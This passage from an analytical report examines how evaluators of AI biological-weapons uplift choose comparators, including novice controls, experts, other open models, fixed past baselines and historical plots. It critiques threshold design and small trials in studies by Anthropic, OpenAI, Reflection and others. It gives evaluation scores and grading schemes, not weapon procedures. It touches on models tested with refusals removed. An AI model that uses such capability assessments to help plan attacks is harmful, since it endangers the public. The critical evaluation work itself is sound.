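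There is again no human comparison for longer or less familiar tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic tried a version in which models had up to 24 hours and could study eight earlier attempts with their scores. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures. These conditions are closer to real research, but no person had worked under them, so how either model compares with a specialist is unknown. A second test from Dyno, on predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble, has no human scores. Anthropic instead judges models against an existing protein-prediction program, which Opus 5 beat.

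## How does the choice of comparator change the conclusion?

An evaluator could report Zhang and colleagues' virology results by stating that models raised novices' scores by 22.6 percentage points, that models made novices more than five times as accurate, or that novices with models did slightly better than experts. All three statements match the data, but a reader who saw only one could judge the danger very differently depending on which it was.

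### Four figures from three scores

The internet-only control group scored 5.1% (C), novices with models scored 27.7% (A, the assisted score), and experts scored 22.2% (E).

| Measure | Formula | Result on the virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | A − C | 0.277 − 0.051 = 0.226 |
| Ratio to the control group | A ÷ C | 0.277 ÷ 0.051 = 5.4 |
| Ratio to the experts | A ÷ E | 0.277 ÷ 0.222 = 1.25 |
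| Share of the novice-to-expert gap closed | (A − C) ÷ (E − C) | 0.226 ÷ 0.171 = 132% |

We calculated the share of the gap closed from the scores published by Zhang and colleagues, who don't report it themselves. A share of 0% would mean that models hadn't helped novices, and 100% would mean that novices with models scored the same as the experts.

The ratio to the control group is the most striking of these figures and the least stable. The control group's true score could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, and over that range the ratio falls from about 28 to 3, while the share of the gap closed stays between 126% and 142%. Converting the scores to accuracy per statement, as in the earlier illustration of exact-match scoring, reduces the ratio from 5.4 to 1.3, but the share of the gap closed is still 117%.

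The share becomes misleading when experts barely outscore the control group. If the control group scored 20%, experts 22% and novices with models 24%, the models would have closed 200% of the gap by adding four percentage points. The share is also uncertain because the scores are. On the virology test, the interval for novices with models runs from about 20% to 36%, which alone puts the share between 87% and 181%. The data therefore support the claim that models closed most of the gap, but not that they closed all of it.

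A single expert average also doesn't show how people with intermediate levels of training perform. For a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic collected scores from people with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in a relevant field and people with relevant doctorates. An evaluator can then see which of the three groups a model outscores.

### From a test score to a claim about weapons

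The comparison with the control group supports the claim that a model gives untrained people answers they would not have found on the web. This is the closest of the four figures to the developers' thresholds for novices. The ratio to the experts supports the claim that someone without training can now get specialist-level answers to questions that somebody else has written. The share of the gap closed combines these two comparisons to estimate how much of the advantage of training a model replaces on this test.

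None of these figures is the chance of completing a whole project. A score of 27.7% is the proportion of questions answered correctly, and people in a laboratory can retry a step or fail at something the test didn't cover. The effect of better answers also depends on everything else the project requires. Suppose a project has five stages, and a model raises the chance of passing one of them from 10% to 50%. If the chance of passing each of the other four is 90%, the chance of completing the project rises from about 7% to 33%. If the chance of passing each of the other four is 10%, it rises from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000.

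The ratio is five in both cases, but the added risk is thousands of times greater in the first. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms. It notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### A threshold above the top of the scale

Ratios cause a different problem when the control group does fairly well. Anthropic compared groups of 8 to 10 people in the weapon-planning trial that contributed to its decision about Claude Opus 4. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with research tools and without safeguards, but got no hints on how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

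The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had set a threshold of five times for significant additional risk, and considered the risk acceptable at 2.8 times or less.

The upper mark was five times the baseline score of 25%, or 125%. If the scale ended at 100%, the highest possible ratio was four, so the result could not have reached that mark even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan. Ho and Berg noticed this problem but could not tell whether it applied, because Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores.

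Anthropic had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this meant a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the control group averaged 25% and adding 80 points gives 105%. Both thresholds would require a perfect score if the control group averaged exactly 20%, so Anthropic may have expected a slightly weaker control group.

The lower mark was attainable, because 2.8 times the control average of 25% is 70%. Opus 4 fell below it, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which was sensible given how few people took part. Anthropic reports a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both the control and Opus 4 averages. Even on the most favourable reading, that this describes the spread of individual scores, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

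Other measures of the same result behave differently near the top of the scale. Opus 4 closed 51% of the gap between the control group's score and a perfect score, and Sonnet 4 closed 23%. An odds ratio, which Zhang and colleagues used, has no upper limit and would be about 5.1 for Opus 4. Odds are a poor fit here because a rubric score isn't a probability, but the example shows how the same result could meet or miss a fivefold threshold depending on the measure.

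A high control score can hide uplift altogether. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to help. Control scores may also rise as ordinary web searches return better answers. If the planning trial's control group had averaged 35%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 1.8, even though the model was just as capable.

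### Is the new model worse than what people already have?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about comparing it with experts or the internet than with the models people can already use. This comparison matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw them later. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

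Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared their worst-case version of gpt-oss with three kinds of comparator before the model's release in August 2025.

The worst-case version beat an approximate expert score of 20% on long written questions about biological threats but scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It generally outscored three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), though often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on protocol errors and clearly ahead of all three on TroubleshootingBench. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

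The third comparator was OpenAI's o3, in a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. The worst-case gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was available. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

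The comparison with open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not prepare the other models as thoroughly. The comparison with o3 could understate it, because OpenAI can monitor o3 users and block some of their requests but cannot do either with a downloaded model. An open model that is slightly weaker than a closed one could therefore give some people more help than they could get before.

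### Beam against experts and against other open models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how much the conclusion can change when only the comparator changes. Reflection, which developed Beam, compared it with 12 other open models and with expert scores on four of SecureBio's written tests.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Best open model | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
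| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 31% | Beam, 61% | 1st |

Beam scored at least 15 points above the expert reference on every test. A developer that required additional safeguards once a model outscored specialists would have had to add them. The same scores also support Reflection's rating of Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its framework means that the model doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. Beam's first place on the pathogen test hardly affects the rating, since the five best models were within one point of each other.

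### What 20 novices can show about Beam

In Reflection's trial with novices, ten people used the pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had at most an undergraduate education, in fields outside science and engineering. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, using only their assigned model. An expert graded the plans on 14 pass-or-fail items and gave extra credit for how far each plan got through the steps in order.

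Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. However, one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection saw slight evidence that Beam was safer than Kimi K3 and concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

The claim about relative safety has almost no support. If the models were equally helpful, the person who scored 56 was just as likely to be in either group, so chance alone could have reversed the result.

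The trial had no internet-only group, which would normally make it impossible to estimate uplift. But nobody can score below zero, so a participant who scored zero with a model cannot have gained any points from it. The trial is reasonable evidence that most people with this background make no progress in five hours.

A trial with groups of ten doesn't show how rare high scorers are. If one novice in four could score higher with Beam than anyone in the trial did, a group of ten would still include no such person about 6% of the time. With Kimi K3, one person in ten did get a substantial score. Reflection was right that this outlier made the average unreliable, but if the concern is that a few people might succeed, the outlier is the most important result in the trial. A small sample leaves it unclear whether a model gives material uplift, so Reflection's conclusion that it doesn't is too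 strong.

Refusals could explain some of the zeros. On a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If the version in the trial refused as often, participants may have scored zero because Beam refused their requests, not because it lacked the ability to help. Those zeros would be poor evidence of what an open-weight model can help people do, since users can remove its tendency to refuse.

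### How small steps add up

Even if developers measured marginal risk perfectly, small increases could add up to a large one, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open model scores four points higher than the best existing one, about the lead that gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1. No developer would call four points a material change. After seven such releases, the best open model would have risen from 22%, the average for expert virologists, to 50%.

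When new models are compared only with existing ones, total risk can rise without anyone detecting it, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and says developers should not base open-weight releases on comparisons with their own previous ones. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that under OpenAI's approach, a series of releases could reach the High threshold without any single large step, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

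Competition makes this harder to avoid. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify deploying a model partly by how much risk it adds relative to competitors' models. If several companies reason this way, each can use the others' models to justify deploying its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how companies could also count the models they expect competitors to release, with each behaving recklessly because it assumes the others will.

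There is still a good argument for the marginal comparison. Withholding a model does little to protect anyone if people can download an equally capable one, and it deprives harmless users of the model's benefits. But this argument applies to one release at a time and relies on the earlier releases having been acceptable, so Beam's similarity to Kimi K3 is reassuring only to someone who already thinks Kimi K3 poses little risk.

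One remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed to measure success relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. A model that looks unremarkable next to recent competitors could still far exceed that baseline. Evaluators also need to repeat the comparison after release, because people can keep modifying an open model and combining it with new tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting explicit triggers for doing so.

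### Standards that don't move

The clearest fixed standard is a plan with no critical errors. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as the control group, which suggests the model had a large effect. But every participant made critical errors, so the groups did not differ by the fixed standard.

The pass-or-fail standard is closer to what matters in practice, since a plan with a fatal mistake will not work as written. But a developer using this standard cannot see progress until somebody passes. In Anthropic's later protocol trials, people made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but recording only whether plans were complete would have shown no change. An attacker who found and corrected the last few errors could also succeed with a plan that had failed the test.

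Two thresholds can work better than one. For a pair of long virology tasks that models do alone, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ability it was worried about and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Scores in between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. These scores credit the model with its success over five attempts, so whether a model reaches a fixed threshold depends partly on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

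### Several comparators in one study

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) applied several kinds of standard to the same plans in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers came from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, the firm that also helped Reflection write its grading rubric.

The researchers defined biology novices as people who had taken at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics but had not finished a biology degree. Participants had to plan every stage of an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, from acquiring materials to release. Each received the same scenario and a fixed budget.

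The next comparison was between people with and without the model. In the biology part, 90 people spent a six-hour session planning with an ordinary search engine, and 49 others planned with the model from the start. Comparing the two groups shows whether the model helps people create a plan. Half of the search-engine group returned for a second, four-hour session and revised their plans with the model. Comparing their original and revised plans is meant to show whether the model helps people improve an existing plan.

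Technical and operational experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. The researchers also set several fixed thresholds for the 94 plans written or revised with the model, and judged that a model provided uplift overall only if it exceeded all of them.

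| What the researchers measured | Comparator | Mark | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | Plans made with a search engine | Significant gain of at least 10% of the scale | Not met |
| Expert-level instruction | A teacher with a relevant PhD | 10% of ratings | 19%, met |
| Technical instructions from the model | A list of keywords | 70% of plans | 96%, met |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Past biological plots | 26% | 7%, not met |
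| Estimated chance of mass casualties | Past biological plots | 4% | 2.6%, not met |

Someone who looked only at the expert standard would conclude that the model had crossed a dangerous threshold, but the control group alone would suggest that it had made no material difference. In Gupta and colleagues' view, the model offered expert-level instruction in every field they tested, so such instruction doesn't distinguish fields with uplift from fields without it. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and it no longer appeared in a repeat test after changes to the model and its filters.

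### What the framework assumes

The figures for past plots come from a database of real incidents. Of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 (about 26%) led to an agent being used. None caused 100 or more casualties, so the researchers used the four plots that caused at least ten to set an upper limit of 4% on the rate of attacks with 100 or more. That limit is reasonable, since finding no attacks of that size among 89 plots is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.3%.

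The historical rate is a count of what happened, while the rate for the new plans is the experts' guess about what would happen. Technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and operational experts put it at 19.6%. The framework uses the lower number. An average of the two would have been about 11%, well above the 4% mark, so the result depended on the rule for combining the panels' estimates. Using the lower number is defensible because a plan fails if either its science or its logistics fails. However, each panel was supposed to estimate the chance for the whole plan, so a sevenfold disagreement is mainly a reason to distrust both estimates.

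The test of revised plans lacks a proper control group. People who returned for the second session had both the model and four more hours, and they might also have improved their plans with a search engine. The study could have separated the effects of the model and the extra time by having the other half of the search-engine group return without the model. Requiring a gain on new plans as well prevents a finding of uplift based on revised plans alone, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss. With groups of 49 and 90, and a correction for about 29 comparisons, the difference in the new plans would have had to be roughly 0.7 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

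Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as help beyond other publicly available research or tools. Other AI models are publicly available tools, but the control group had only a search engine. Giving the control group an existing model would have matched the definition more closely and would probably have shown a smaller gain.

The choice of participants is an assumption too. The framework excludes people with no relevant training, on the grounds that they couldn't act on a model's advice. Many of the people in the Beam trial might not have qualified, which makes their zeros less surprising. The framework also excludes trained biologists, partly to avoid confusing existing expertise with help from the model, but a control group with equal training would prevent that confusion. A better reason to exclude them is that most safety frameworks are about novices, but excluding them means we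 can't infer from a negative result how much the model helps experts.

### Matching the comparator to the decision

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by deciding what the result is for before choosing what to compare it with.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Typical error | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | Does the model add to what untrained people can already do? | Relying on a ratio when the control score is near zero or near the top of the scale | Whether a model needs safeguards against misuse by novices |
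| Experts without a model | Can the model supply specialist-level answers? | Treating a written score as the ability to complete a project | Whether to rule out expert-level knowledge or pay for a trial with people |
| Experts with and without a model | How much does the model help trained people? | Mistaking differences between experts for an effect of the model | Whether skilled users need stricter controls |
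| Existing models | Does this release add to what people can already get? | Treating a small trial that finds no difference as proof that there is none | Whether to release one particular model |
| The tools of a fixed past year | How far has the total level of help risen? | Forgetting that attackers now have newer tools | Policy for a whole series of releases |
| A plan with no critical errors | Is the result good enough to work? | Overlooking progress that stops just short of the mark | Whether to apply the strongest safeguards |
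| Past attacks | Does a plan look more likely to succeed than real plots have been? | Comparing experts' guesses with counts of real events | Whether graders' estimates are plausible |
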